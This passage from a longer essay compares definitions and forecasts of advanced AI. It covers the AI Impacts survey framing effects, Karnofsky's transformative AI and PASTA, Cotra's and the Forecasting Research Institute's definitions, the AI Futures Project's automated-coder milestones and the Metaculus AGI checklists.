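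Some evidence suggests that researchers do not work out their HLMI date from particular tasks. Between 2016 and 2023, the forecast for HLMI moved 14 years earlier, but the forecasts for 15 of the 18 tasks in the 2016 survey moved later. These changes can be consistent, because the HLMI date depends on the hardest tasks, while many of the 18 were fairly easy and their expected dates had to move later if machines had not yet done them. Still, this pattern would also be expected if people answer the HLMI question from a general impression of how fast AI is progressing.

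Grace and colleagues made a third estimate by asking respondents how much of the way to human-level performance their own area of AI had come since they started working in it, then projecting that pace forward. The median projection was 19 years, much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for FAOL. But each projection covers only one area, and HLMI requires machines to do every task, including those in the slowest area, so the result supports the HLMI date only weakly.

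### An experiment that would separate the causes

AI Impacts has kept its questions almost identical from round to round so that it can compare the answers. But this means the FAOL group always gets a different wording from the HLMI group, several extra questions beforehand and no assumption about disruption. More rounds of this kind cannot show which of these three differences affects the answers.

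A new survey could vary them separately. Half the respondents would forecast every task and half every occupation. In each group, a randomly chosen half would first answer the questions about particular jobs. Each of the resulting four groups would then be split at random, with one half reading the assumption about disruption. With as many answers as in 2023, each of the final eight groups would have about 310 people.

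If the earlier questions cause the gap, people who forecast HLMI after thinking about surgeons and the last occupation should also give late dates. If the assumption about disruption causes it, adding that assumption to the FAOL question should make the forecasts earlier. Any gap that remains between groups whose questions differ only in the words "task" and "occupation" must come from how people understand those words.

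It would then still be unclear whether respondents believe the events differ or just failed to notice how close they are. To find out, one could show each person both questions at the end, point out the argument that HLMI implies FAOL, and let them change their answers. Those who moved one date to match the other would have been responding to the framing. One could ask anyone who kept a long gap to name an occupation that would survive even though machines did all its tasks better and more cheaply. AI Impacts already tests its questions by having people talk through their thinking as they answer, and the same method could show what they picture when they read "every task".

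### Fixed years and fixed probabilities

All the survey's questions about dates are subject to a second framing effect, which depends on whether people are given fixed probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and asked for years, or given fixed years and asked for probabilities. Each person gets the same format throughout to avoid confusion.

In the 2023 survey, the 50% point for HLMI was 17 years away (2040) among people who were given probabilities and asked for years, and 34 years away (2057) among people who were given years and asked for probabilities. Both groups saw the same definition of HLMI. Grace and colleagues also found later dates with fixed years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. The published date of 2047 combines the two formats, and neither group gave that date on its own.

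Grace and colleagues do not explain the effect. The fixed-probability format may make people assume that the event will happen. Someone who has to name the year by which HLMI is 90% likely must suppose that such a year exists, whereas someone who has to give a probability for 2073 can write 15% without supposing this.

This effect cannot explain the gap between HLMI and FAOL, because both questions used both formats, but it matters for judging changes over time. The HLMI forecast moved 13 years closer between 2022 and 2023, less than the 17-year difference between the two formats within a single round. The change still has better support than that comparison suggests, because even the fixed-year group of 2023 expected HLMI in 34 years, while the combined sample of 2022 expected it in 37.

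### Quoting a single year

Newspapers and companies tend to reduce the survey results to one date. Adamczewski, who reanalysed the 2023 answers, would leave the median year out of even a very short summary and give two points on the curve instead. In his summary, experts think it unlikely (20%) that automating all tasks or occupations will be feasible by 2048, but likely (80%) by 2103. Readers who see this 55-year span are less likely to mistake the forecast for a prediction about one particular year.

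I think this is an improvement, but "all tasks or occupations" treats HLMI and FAOL as one event. That makes sense if the argument above is right and the two nearly coincide, but readers then cannot tell that some of the 55 years comes from two groups answering differently worded questions. Giving both dates, 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, would show the problem more plainly.

A range for the combined forecast is also a poor measure of how much respondents disagree. Their answers varied widely in both 2022 and 2023. The margin of error around the combined curve was narrower in 2023, but Grace and colleagues warn that this reflects a larger sample, not a growing consensus.

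AI Impacts accepts much of the criticism. Its FAQ lists inconsistent and unreliable predictions as the first of the survey's serious weaknesses, and calls the forecasts rough estimates. It also published Adamczewski's reanalysis on its website, along with open-source code that lets anyone analyse the answers differently. It defends asking the question by arguing that any government decision to rush or regulate a technology already depends on someone's guess about what the technology will do. AI Impacts would rather have the stated guesses of many well-informed people than the unstated guesses of whoever makes the decision.

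Critics have also objected to the surveys' low response rates, which were 17% in 2022, 15% in 2023 and 10% in 2024. AI Impacts replies that large surveys of specialists often do no better, and that it pays respondents and keeps the invitation vague to avoid attracting people with strong views. Of the biases it has measured, only one is clearly relevant to the HLMI date, and it would make the published year too late. People who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI sooner than others but were only 84% as likely as the average invitee to respond.

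Another defence is that the average of many poor guesses can be fairly accurate, as Grace and colleagues point out. That is true when people err in different directions and their errors cancel, but not when a question's wording pushes most of them the same way. If the questions about surgeons and the last occupation lead people to give dates that are too late, the average of the 774 answers will also be too late, and collecting more answers would not correct it.

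## Transformative AI and the automation of research

Müller and Bostrom asked when machines would be able to do people's work, as did AI Impacts. Holden Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, instead asked when transformative AI (TAI) would arrive, which he defined as AI that "precipitates a transition" on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution, or a larger one. Karnofsky then ran Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving. It was about to make the risks of advanced AI a major priority, and he had to say which AI he meant.

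### Why Karnofsky defined AI by its effect

As a grant-maker, Karnofsky ranked causes by how many people they affected and how deeply, and considered the highest imaginable impact of each, however unlikely. In US policy, the most extreme outcomes he had considered were worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year. He thought a larger comparison was fair for AI, and chose the agricultural and industrial revolutions because he believed both had permanently changed the nature of civilisation. Two such events had happened in about 10,000 years, one within the last 300, so he thought it would be a mistake to dismiss another as unprecedented.

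Karnofsky defined transformative AI by its effect, which let him put aside questions that do not bear on impact, such as whether a machine is conscious. His definition also covers machines that lack many human abilities. He imagines an AI that analyses scientific papers, proposes hypotheses and designs experiments, and so speeds up technology as much as the industrial revolution did. Such an AI might be unable to teach a class or manage a hotel. It would then fail Müller and Bostrom's definition of HLMI, which requires a machine to be able to carry out most professions, and the definition of AGI that Karnofsky took from Wikipedia, which requires it to be able to perform any intellectual task a human can. A funder who prepared only for HLMI or AGI could therefore miss it.

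Karnofsky wanted to include such systems partly because their risks and benefits might differ from those of a superintelligence. These systems also affected his forecast, because he thought there were many possible paths to TAI and that some did not require machines to replicate most of what human brains do.

If nearly any HLMI would also be transformative, TAI should be about as likely as HLMI by any given year, or more likely. Karnofsky read the poll by Müller and Bostrom this way. For a 10% chance of HLMI, the most-cited authors in that poll gave a median year of 2024 and a mean of 2034. Both years fell within two decades of his writing, so he took the poll as some support for his own forecast of at least a 10% chance of TAI by 2036.

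Karnofsky put little weight on the poll because he suspected that most respondents had answered without much thought. He relied more on long discussions with three friends who were young AI researchers, including Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. He had only moderate confidence in the 10% figure, but he was highly confident that a thorough investigation would arrive at 1% or more.

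### The detailed definition

Karnofsky admitted that his short definition left a great deal to judgement, so he added a longer one. An AI counts as transformative if it meets at least one of these conditions:

- It could do everything human scientists do, without their help, in developing a technology that people eventually credit as the main driver of a transition on that scale.
- It can perform the tasks that made up most full-time jobs worldwide in 2016, or that earned more than half of all wages, without human help and at roughly the cost of employing people.
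- It is itself the main driver of such a transition, as surveillance systems or autonomous weapons might be.

A judge could apply the condition about jobs without waiting for any transition. Karnofsky also fixed the tasks at those of 2016, so new professions don't change the test. He accepts a count by either jobs or wages, but the two could give different answers. Pay is much higher in rich countries, so half of the world's wages go to far fewer than half of its workers. A system that could do office work but not farm work might therefore meet the condition for wages but not the one for jobs.

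Neither definition strictly implies the other. For example, if every government banned a machine that could do most jobs cheaply, the machine would meet the detailed definition, but no transition would follow. Karnofsky thought anything meeting the detailed definition would quite likely meet the short one too, and he used the detailed one for his forecast.

Readers still misunderstood the scale he had in mind. In a later note on the term, Open Philanthropy blamed this partly on talk of a "4th industrial revolution", which usually means something much smaller. The note charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history to show the difference. These measures changed much more after the first industrial revolution than around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars.

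### The virtual professional

Ajeya Cotra, who worked for Open Philanthropy, turned TAI into something she could forecast from computing costs. Her 2020 report defines TAI as software, either one program or a collection of programs, with "at least as profound an impact on the world's trajectory as the Industrial Revolution". Hadshar quotes this definition in a review of forecasts, written with the Forecasting Research Institute.

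That wording is no easier to measure than Karnofsky's, but Cotra also gave an example of software that would have such an impact, a "virtual professional". AISafety.info, an introductory website on AI safety, describes this as a program that can do most remote jobs. Because people do remote jobs through a computer, the program would not need a body, and an employer could test it by giving it the work. Cotra's model estimates when enough computing power to train a transformative program will be affordable. In 2020, her own forecast gave a 50% chance of TAI by 2050, and in 2022 she moved that date forward to 2040.

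Cotra expected her model to be too optimistic about the next few years, because a shortage of data, slow testing or regulation could delay TAI even after the computing became affordable. She expected it to be too pessimistic about dates fifty or more years ahead, because researchers would probably have found another path to TAI by then. Like Karnofsky, she considered TAI easier to reach than HLMI as defined in the AI Impacts surveys, because machines that only complement human workers could bring TAI about.

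### World output above 115% of its peak

The Forecasting Research Institute instead defined TAI by growth in real GDP, which is economic output adjusted for inflation. In 2022 it ran a four-month tournament on catastrophic risks with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions on shorter-run questions. In a follow-up survey, it counted TAI as having arrived once "global real GDP during a year exceeds 115%" of the highest figure for any earlier full year.

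If the best year so far produced 100 units, a later year has to produce more than 115 to count. World output usually grows by about 3% a year, which doubles it in about 23 years. At 15% a year it would double in five. Because the survey measures growth from the previous peak, an ordinary recovery does not count. If a pandemic cut output from 100 to 90, a 15% rebound would bring it only to 103.5. Output would have to grow by almost 28% in a year to pass 115.

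Anyone with the statistics can apply this test, but it gives odd results near the threshold. An economy that grew by 14% a year for a decade would not qualify, even though it would become 3.7 times as large, while one that grew by 16% in a single year and then stagnated would. The wording also does not mention AI, so growth from any other cause would count. The industrial revolution itself would not have qualified, because world output has never grown at close to 15% a year. The threshold makes more sense as a test of how much growth speeds up, since going from 3% to 15% is a fivefold increase.

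The same survey asked about AGI, defined as a scenario in which "cheap AI systems are fully substitutable for human labor" or AI causes a comparably profound transformation. It also asked whether output would pass the 115% threshold by 2100, without calling that TAI. The table shows the median answers.

| Group | AGI by 2070 | TAI by 2070 | Output above 115% of its peak by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
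| Superforecasters | 13% | 3.8% | 3% |
| All experts | 25% | 16% | 10% |
| Domain experts | 20% | 15% | 5% |

Karnofsky meant TAI to be easier to reach than AGI, but all three groups considered it less likely. Many respondents evidently thought that AI could replace human labour, or change society as profoundly, without output ever rising by 15% in a year. The growth threshold is therefore probably too strict a measure of Karnofsky's concept.

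The last two columns are inconsistent. They describe the same event, and the last column allows thirty more years, so its probabilities should be at least as high. Instead, they are lower in every group, and domain experts gave the longer period only a third of the probability they gave the shorter one. The same number of people answered both questions, so a difference between samples probably doesn't explain this. Perhaps the name "transformative AI" made respondents think of powerful AI in general, while the question without the name made them think of growth statistics. If so, the numerical definition did not fully replace their vague idea of the term.

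Cotra's method gives a much higher figure for superforecasters. Hadshar used their tournament forecasts for some of the inputs to Cotra's model, and these implied about a 35% chance that enough computing for TAI would be affordable by 2070. When the survey asked superforecasters about TAI directly, they gave 3.8%. Part of the difference may come from Cotra's estimate of how much computing TAI needs, which Hadshar kept unchanged and superforecasters may not share. Superforecasters may also have doubted that a virtual professional would make the economy grow by 15% a year.

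### Three levels of transformation

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone argued in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that writers were using "transformative" for changes of very different sizes. The political scientist Michael Horowitz, for example, used it for any AI that goes beyond a narrow task but falls short of superintelligence, a definition that doesn't mention the AI's effects. Consulting firms used it for changes already under way in banks.

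Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone start from what all transformative changes have in common, which they think is that nobody can practically reverse them. A change is practically irreversible if no motivated group could undo it, even with the will, knowledge and resources to try. Removing electricity today, for instance, would probably cause catastrophic loss of life. They exclude racial and gender bias in AI systems on the same ground, because they think society can reverse it to a significant degree. They then divide transformative AI by the breadth of the change and by how extreme it is:

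- **Narrowly transformative AI** could irreversibly change one domain, as nuclear weapons changed warfare.
- **Transformative AI** could irreversibly change most important aspects of life, as electricity and the internal combustion engine did. A widespread rise in productivity is a main sign of it.
- **Radically transformative AI** could do the same and also radically change the measures of human progress and well-being, on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution.

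Karnofsky's TAI corresponds to *radically* transformative AI on this scale. Plain "transformative AI" now refers to AI with a smaller impact, which could arrive decades earlier, so anyone comparing dates for TAI has to check which definition each forecaster used.

The two lower levels may also be close. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone thought that wider use of existing surveillance technology could be narrowly transformative without further technical advances, and that language models might bring about the middle level if they kept improving as they got larger. For the radical level, they expected AI that could do most economically relevant tasks, either as one human-level machine or as many separate services.

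The levels need not occur in order. Nuclear weapons transformed warfare but did not lead, at least directly, to a wider transformation. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone also think a sudden advance could have radical effects without any smaller transformation beforehand as a warning.

### Effects that arrive after the decisions

If TAI is defined by its effects, its arrival may be dated long after the system that causes them is built. Factories took decades to gain from electricity, and Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone attribute such delays partly to the need for complementary inventions. Someone watching growth statistics could therefore conclude that TAI had not arrived even though the system that would cause it had been in use for twenty years.

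Open Philanthropy predicts only that developments in the next few decades may "lock in" AI's effect, not that the full effect will have occurred by then. It compares this to 1810, when the industrial revolution may already have been bound to transform the world, although most of the transformation was still to come. Separating the arrival of TAI from its effects in this way makes TAI even harder to recognise, because nobody in 1810 could have shown that the outcome was settled.

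The word "precipitates" causes a related difficulty, because it could mean that an AI actually causes the transition or only that it is powerful enough to do so. Suppose the AI of 2030 would transform society after thirty years of adoption, and the AI of 2033 after two. The later AI would cause the transition by 2035, long before the earlier one could have done so in 2060. TAI would then date from 2033 on the first reading and from 2030 on the second. On the second reading, a forecaster who thinks that today's AI would eventually transform society has to say that TAI already exists.

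Defining TAI by its effects also makes its arrival date depend on adoption and regulation, but two of the definitions avoid this. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone require only the *potential* for irreversible change, and Karnofsky's condition about jobs requires only that the machine can do the work. This moves TAI from the last of RAND's stages, societal transformation, towards the first, capability. However, whether an AI has that "potential" is a matter of opinion until the change happens.

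People living through a change also find it hard to judge whether it is as large as the industrial revolution. That revolution took about a century in Britain, and Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone report that scholars still disagree about how much the steam engine alone contributed. Karnofsky's detailed definition depends partly on such a judgement, namely which technology people "ultimately" credit. He offered it to help individuals decide for themselves whether TAI had arrived, which is enough for a funder but not for settling a bet between people who disagree.

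These delays would matter most to someone who used TAI as a signal to act. By the time economists confirmed a year of 15% growth, companies would have built the AI responsible for it, and governments would have missed the chance to set rules beforehand. Karnofsky instead used a forecast of TAI to decide what to fund in 2016, and a forecast can guide decisions long before the event. But funders and governments also need to know what to watch for in the meantime, and a capability that comes before the transformation is more useful for that.

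### PASTA

In 2021, Karnofsky introduced the term PASTA, short for "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement", in *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* on his blog, Cold Takes. He defined it as AI, either one system or a collection of systems, that can automate essentially "all of the human activities needed to speed up scientific and technological advancement".

PASTA resembles the condition about scientists in Karnofsky's 2016 definition, but it no longer depends on which technology the machines go on to invent or whom historians credit. Karnofsky also wanted to avoid what he called the "unnecessary baggage" of the debate about AGI. He argued that something narrower than AGI would be enough to make this the most important century in history, so readers who doubted that machines would ever have general intelligence could still take his argument seriously.

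Karnofsky argued that human minds limit the pace of invention. Computers already help with research, but people still have to do parts of it, and the number of people grows slowly. PASTA would remove that limit, because systems that do research can be copied. If they were also as good as people at finding ways to build more and better PASTA systems, their ideas would lead to more systems, which would produce more ideas. He thought the result could be an explosion of science and technology.

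He also described how developers might build it. They could train separate AIs to write papers, design experiments and plan manufacturing, then train others to manage this work and to judge whether a paper was original or contained errors. He expected companies to sell many AI systems for different uses until a set of them could do everything in research that had required a human. He did not expect any single project to do all this on purpose.

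PASTA is easier to recognise than an industrial revolution, but its definition still leaves much unspecified. Karnofsky does not say how large the speed-up must be, and machines that did all of a laboratory's work no faster than its staff would be unlikely to cause an explosion. "All of the human activities" should include handling samples and repairing equipment, so PASTA may require good robots. Some experiments also take years whoever runs them, so Karnofsky's argument depends on the further assumption that more and faster researchers would overcome these delays.

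Karnofsky thought PASTA was more likely than not to be developed this century. Hadshar quotes a team in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament that summarised his forecast as more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and 67% by 2100. The 2036 figure is close to the one he gave for TAI in 2016.

### Automated coder and top-expert-dominating AI

The *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicts when AI will reach a series of capabilities, from the full automation of coding to superintelligence. It was developed by the AI Futures Project, a small research group known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*. Coding is only one part of research, but the group expects its automation to speed up everything that follows, because better coding tools help AI companies produce better AI.

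The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines the automated coder milestone as the point when a company developing AGI would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The choice is hypothetical, so the company might still employ engineers for years after reaching the milestone.

To qualify, AIs working without engineers must be worth more to a company than engineers working without AIs. A tool that makes engineers fifty times as productive but does nothing without an engineer to direct it would not qualify. A company that had to choose between the two would keep its engineers and give up the tool, because the tool alone would produce no software.

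The group's later milestone, top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), is an AI "at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks". This is a far higher standard than Müller and Bostrom's "typical human", though it excludes physical work and sets no limit on cost. When the group charts its forecasts for "AGI", it means TED-AI.

Neither definition depends on AI's effect on the economy. But outsiders could not easily check whether an automated coder had arrived, because only the company could say what it would choose.

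### The change of April 2026

In April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, moved his median date for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid 2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid 2030. Their medians for TED-AI also moved about a year and a half earlier.

At that time the model measured progress by METR's time horizon, the length of task an AI can complete with a given reliability, counted in the time a skilled person would need. A forecast then needs estimates of how fast the horizon is growing and what length it must reach before an AI counts as an automated coder.

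METR published a new version of its measurements that showed a faster trend, and three newly tested models, Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, continued it. The group also reexamined the older data. Based on this evidence, Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland settled on 4.5.

Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need, though the wording of the definition did not change. He had thought that it would need to complete three-year tasks 80% of the time, and he cut this to one-year tasks because he was so impressed by Opus 4.6.

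A simple calculation shows roughly how much each change matters. Suppose the horizon starts at one hour and a working year has 2,000 hours. Reaching three years, or 6,000 hours, takes 12.6 doublings, which is 69 months at Kokotajlo's old rate and 50 at his new one. Reaching one year takes 11 doublings, or 44 months at the new rate. The faster growth therefore saves 19 months and the lower requirement another 6. If the lower requirement is applied first, it saves about 9 months. In this example, the lower requirement accounts for about a quarter to a third of the total savings.

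These are not the group's own figures, because its model is more complicated and lets growth speed up as the horizon lengthens. Lifland's forecast also supports the same conclusion. His median moved by about as much as Kokotajlo's, although the group reports no cut in his requirement. He started from a later date, and a faster trend saves more time when the forecast date is further away, but his change shows that the new evidence could move a forecast by a year and a half without any change to the requirement.

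The lower requirement may well be right, because a model can be more useful than its measured horizon suggests. But it is a personal judgement that other people can't check the way they can check METR's measurements. A reader who accepts the measurements but keeps the three-year requirement should give a somewhat later date than Kokotajlo's.

### The forecasts of August 2026

The group soon lost confidence in the time horizon as its only measure. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon does. They added two other ways of estimating the date. One is based on the leading AI company's revenue, and the other, which they trust most, is based on coding uplift.

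Uplift is how many times faster software engineers at AI companies work because of AI. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the group tracks the amount above 1 and assumes in its simplest model that it doubles at a steady rate. If uplift is now U, the automated coder corresponds to an uplift of A, and the amount above 1 doubles every d months, then the waiting time in months is:

t = d × log₂[(A − 1) / (U − 1)]

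Kokotajlo's median estimates are U = 2, A = 20 and d = 5. The amount above 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counted from August 2026, that gives May 2028.

The forecast is weakest in its estimate of the present uplift. A METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. A survey of Anthropic's staff gave an average of 4, which Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead think is probably too high. With Kokotajlo's other two numbers unchanged, the forecast date for the automated coder is May 2029 if the uplift is 1.2 and September 2027 if it is 4.

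A commenter on the AI Futures Project update objected that no speed-up of human coders shows that AI can work without them. Someone replied that AI will take over the work gradually, so the speed-up still indicates how close AI is to working alone. That seems reasonable as long as the last tasks left to engineers are not much harder to automate than the rest. Other readers doubted the revenue method, because a company can sell more AI without the AI becoming more capable. Revenue measures adoption, which the group had left out of its definitions.

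The full model gives an earlier date than the simple formula because uplift speeds up in the full model as AI takes over more coding. According to figures from the model's website that another reader quoted, Kokotajlo's uplift-based median for the automated coder was October 2027. His overall median for TED-AI was November 2028, with a 23% chance of it arriving by the end of 2027. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, gave the automated coder a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035. He had lowered both figures from the model's output because he thought its forecasts were too confident.

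All these dates assume that AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible, for example without a government slowing it down. The AI Futures Project admits that it was previously unclear about this. Its documentation suggested that the forecasts allowed for such delays, but some of the forecasters had assumed there would be none. So even though the group defines its milestones by capability, readers could not tell whether its dates were for what is feasible or for what will happen. Anyone who expects regulation to slow AI down would expect later dates than the August ones.

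The three methods gave similar dates for the automated coder, which Kokotajlo takes as a reason for slightly more confidence. The same people chose the numbers for all three methods, however, which makes the agreement weaker evidence. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, but accept that they may have been biased towards their existing views.

Kokotajlo and Lifland still disagree with each other. According to the AI Futures Project, their largest difference outside the model's explicit numbers is in their intuitions about how far the recent progress of coding agents will go. When a reader of the August update pointed out that their forecasts for TED-AI were not converging, Lifland agreed that this was "somewhat concerning".

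Forecasters outside the group sometimes give similar events lower probabilities. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* gives a little under a 30% chance that AI research and development will be fully automated by the end of 2028, up from an earlier estimate of about 15%. Kokotajlo gives a 50% chance that an AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks will exist by November 2028, and such an AI should be able to do nearly all of that research. His assumption that nothing slows progress down may explain part of the difference.

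## General AI as a list of tests on Metaculus

Metaculus, a public website where anyone can make forecasts, scores its users on how their forecasts turn out. It therefore has to decide whether forecasts were right, which Müller and Bostrom and AI Impacts never had to do for their surveys, so each of its questions comes with resolution criteria. "Most human professions" would be a poor criterion, because reasonable judges could disagree for years about whether AI had met it. The site's two main questions on general AI list a few specific tests instead.

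Unlike survey respondents, Metaculus users choose which questions to answer, can read one another's arguments, and can change their forecasts whenever they like. The site combines their forecasts into a community median that gives more weight to recent forecasts.

### The two checklists

Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) has been open since January 2020. To count as weakly general, an AI system must be able to:

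- reliably pass a Turing test of the type that would win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a contest for chatbots;
- score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, which are sentences with an ambiguous pronoun;
- reach the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
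- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and the normal controls, and explore all 24 rooms after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

Each test covers something that earlier programs did badly. A conversation can turn to any subject. A Winograd schema requires everyday knowledge that grammar does not supply. In "The mug cracked the plate because it was heavy", "it" is the mug, but changing "heavy" to "thin" makes "it" the plate. The exam requires reasoning and reading diagrams, and the limit on past papers makes memorising less useful. The game gives points so rarely that a player has to explore with little feedback, and the limit of 100 hours rules out programs that need years of practice.

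Metaculus describes all four tests as easy for a typical college-educated person, but three-quarters of students score below the required mark in the exam.

Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) opened in August of the same year and is harder. Its tasks need only be ones that "at least some humans" can complete, according to the copy in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*. The system must be able to:

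- pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges ask difficult questions designed to expose the machine;
- assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or something equivalent, from instructions written for people, when connected to suitable robot hardware;
- average at least 90% on a large set of exam-style questions in many subjects, compiled by the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks and colleagues;
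- solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a set of programming exercises, at the first attempt.

The model car test requires physical skill, unlike any of the weak question's tests. The other three tests cover longer and more adversarial conversation, breadth of knowledge, and programming.

Both questions require one "unified" system. Without that rule, a company could connect a chatbot, an exam solver and a game-playing program and claim general AI, although none of the parts could do anything new. In the wording Matuschak copied into his public notes, the system must be integrated enough to, for example, explain its reasoning on an exam problem or report its progress while playing the game. The hypothetical accounting system described earlier, made of four separate programs, would probably fail this rule.

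Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, reprints the rules for settling the harder question. Someone can demonstrate a system that meets every criterion, its developers can credibly state that it would, or a committee of the question's author and two AI experts can decide by majority vote. A vote may therefore settle the question even though its criteria include percentages and a named model car. The event is dated to the first public description of the system.

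### How the dates moved

In July 2023, the median Metaculus forecast for weakly general AI was January 2026, about 25 years earlier than the forecast made in early 2020, according to the Lifeboat Foundation's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* (2023). January 2026 passed with the question still open. The table shows the medians since then.

| When recorded | Weakly general AI | First general AI system |
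|---|---|---|
| December 2024 (weak), February 2025 (general) | December 2026 | April 2030 |
| August 2025 | April 2027 | July 2032 |
| November 2025 | November 2027 | June 2033 |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |
| Latest found, undated | September 2027 | November 2030 |

From December 2024 to July 2026, the date for weakly general AI moved about 20 months later, so forecasters thought it was two years away at both the start and the end of that period. AI improved a great deal in that time, and the AI Futures Project brought its dates forward because of METR's measurements. Forecasters may have been learning more about the question than about AI, in particular that nobody was running the tests. But that can't be the whole explanation, because the date for the first general system also moved about three years later during 2025, and that question has different tests.

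Both dates have since moved earlier. In Metaculus's latest figures, the middle half of the probability runs from September 2026 to November 2029 for weakly general AI, and from March 2028 to October 2036 for the first general system.

The same list includes a question about how long after weakly general AI the first superintelligent AI will arrive, with a median answer of 28 months. Counting from September 2027, that gives January 2030, ten months before the first general AI system. Medians from different groups of people cannot strictly be added, and only 357 people answered the question about superintelligence, against about 1,900 for the general system. The order is still odd, because a superintelligence should be able to follow the instructions for a model car. Forecasters may be allowing for slow progress in robot hardware, or they may have a looser idea of superintelligence than they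 would if the question set out a checklist.

### The contest that closed

The Loebner Prize was never awarded again after the weak question opened. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*, a forecaster's 2023 essay, explains that the organisers last used the traditional format in 2018, held the contest once more in 2019 without judges, and then stopped.

In the old finals, four judges each questioned every bot alongside a human for 25 minutes, and a bot had to fool half the judges to win silver. According to the essay, even a perfect bot would sometimes lose by chance. A judge who could not tell the bot from the person would have to guess, with an even chance of being wrong. The probability of fooling at least two of the four judges would then be 11 in 16, or 69%. The bot would lose nearly a third of its contests, so it is unclear what "reliably" winning would mean.

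A bot can also fail the test by showing more knowledge than a person would have. Steve Worswick, whose chatbot Mitsuku won the bronze medal in 2018, said that a bot that gave the exact population of Norway would not seem very human. A developer who wants a bot to pass has to make it hide some of its ability, and hiding it is of no use to most customers.

Metaculus' moderators have settled one part of the dispute by interpreting the criterion as an adversarial test by "reasonably well informed judges". They based this on the fact that Loebner judges had put Winograd schemas to the chatbots. Fooling casual users for five minutes would not be enough. The interpretation clarifies what sort of test is needed, but someone still has to organise one.

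A criterion that depends directly on a contest can become impossible to resolve if the contest ends. Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021) opened in September 2021, and Metaculus closed it as "Ambiguous" a month later, presumably because there was no longer a prize to win. The weak question avoided this problem because it refers to a test "of the type" that would win the medal. The harder question, written seven months after the weak one, describes the test itself and leaves the site's administrators to judge whether it was well designed.

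### What current systems have passed

Forecasters mostly agree that AI models long ago reached the required scores on the Winograd schemas and the SAT. According to Blockchain News (2026), Wharton professor Ethan Mollick wrote in February 2026 that existing models had met every item except the Atari game. *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games*, a blog post about an early OpenAI agent that operates a computer, makes the same claim and calls the question "resolved in spirit".

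That seems right about the Winograd schemas. It is right about the SAT score too, but the rule also requires that the training data include fewer than ten SAT exams. Companies train their models on text from the internet and do not publish all of it, so outsiders cannot check whether a model meets this limit. A strict judge could reject a perfect mark from any leading commercial model.

The claim is weakest for the Turing test. According to the 2023 essay, an unpractised judge could usually spot a bot within two minutes, and this test was the hardest of the four because a judge can keep attacking any weakness. That opinion of 2023 models is weak evidence about those of 2026. But nobody has staged the old finals, or a close equivalent with informed judges, and had the moderators accept the result. Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022), which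 describes a demanding version of the test, was also still open in October 2025, with a median forecast of May 2029.

Forecasters complain about *Montezuma's Revenge* more than any other item. In *Is weakly general AI already possible?*, an early discussion of the question, one commenter was amused that a text-only program might fall short only because it could not play the game. On Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, a user bet against it because of the game and the rule about a unified system.

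The blog post about Operator reports an informal attempt to get round the problem. Its author made a much simpler platform game with shapes the agent could recognise. Operator worked out how to use a grappling tool that the instructions barely explained, then got stuck on a ladder because it could not see itself climbing. It finished after the author told it to keep pressing "up". The author concluded that Operator met the criterion's original intention, but admitted that the real game's graphics and controls seemed far beyond it. The criterion requires a system to learn from the screen using the normal controls, so the experiment suggests Operator would have failed. Later agents are much stronger, but none has settled the question in a formal attempt.

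Forecasters do not seem to expect the game itself to delay AI for long. In November 2025, Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021) gave April 2026 as the date when AI would learn the game in under 30 minutes, which is one two-hundredth of the time the weak question allows. The median for the weak question was November 2027, a year and a half later. The two questions are not perfectly comparable, since a specialised program might satisfy the first and "learn to play" may demand less than visiting all 24 rooms. But much of the remaining delay probably comes from the Turing test, the requirement for a unified system, or the lack of anyone with a reason to try, since a company that sells AI to businesses gains little by training its best model on a game from 1984.

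A list of tests can make the forecast date too late, because the question stays open if even one test is neglected. The more tests a list includes to make sure that the system is general, the more likely it is that one will become obsolete or that nobody will bother to run it. This complicates the view of the RAND researchers who expected dates on forecasting platforms to be too early because concrete tests are easier than AGI in the broad sense.

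### Whether forecasters read the criteria

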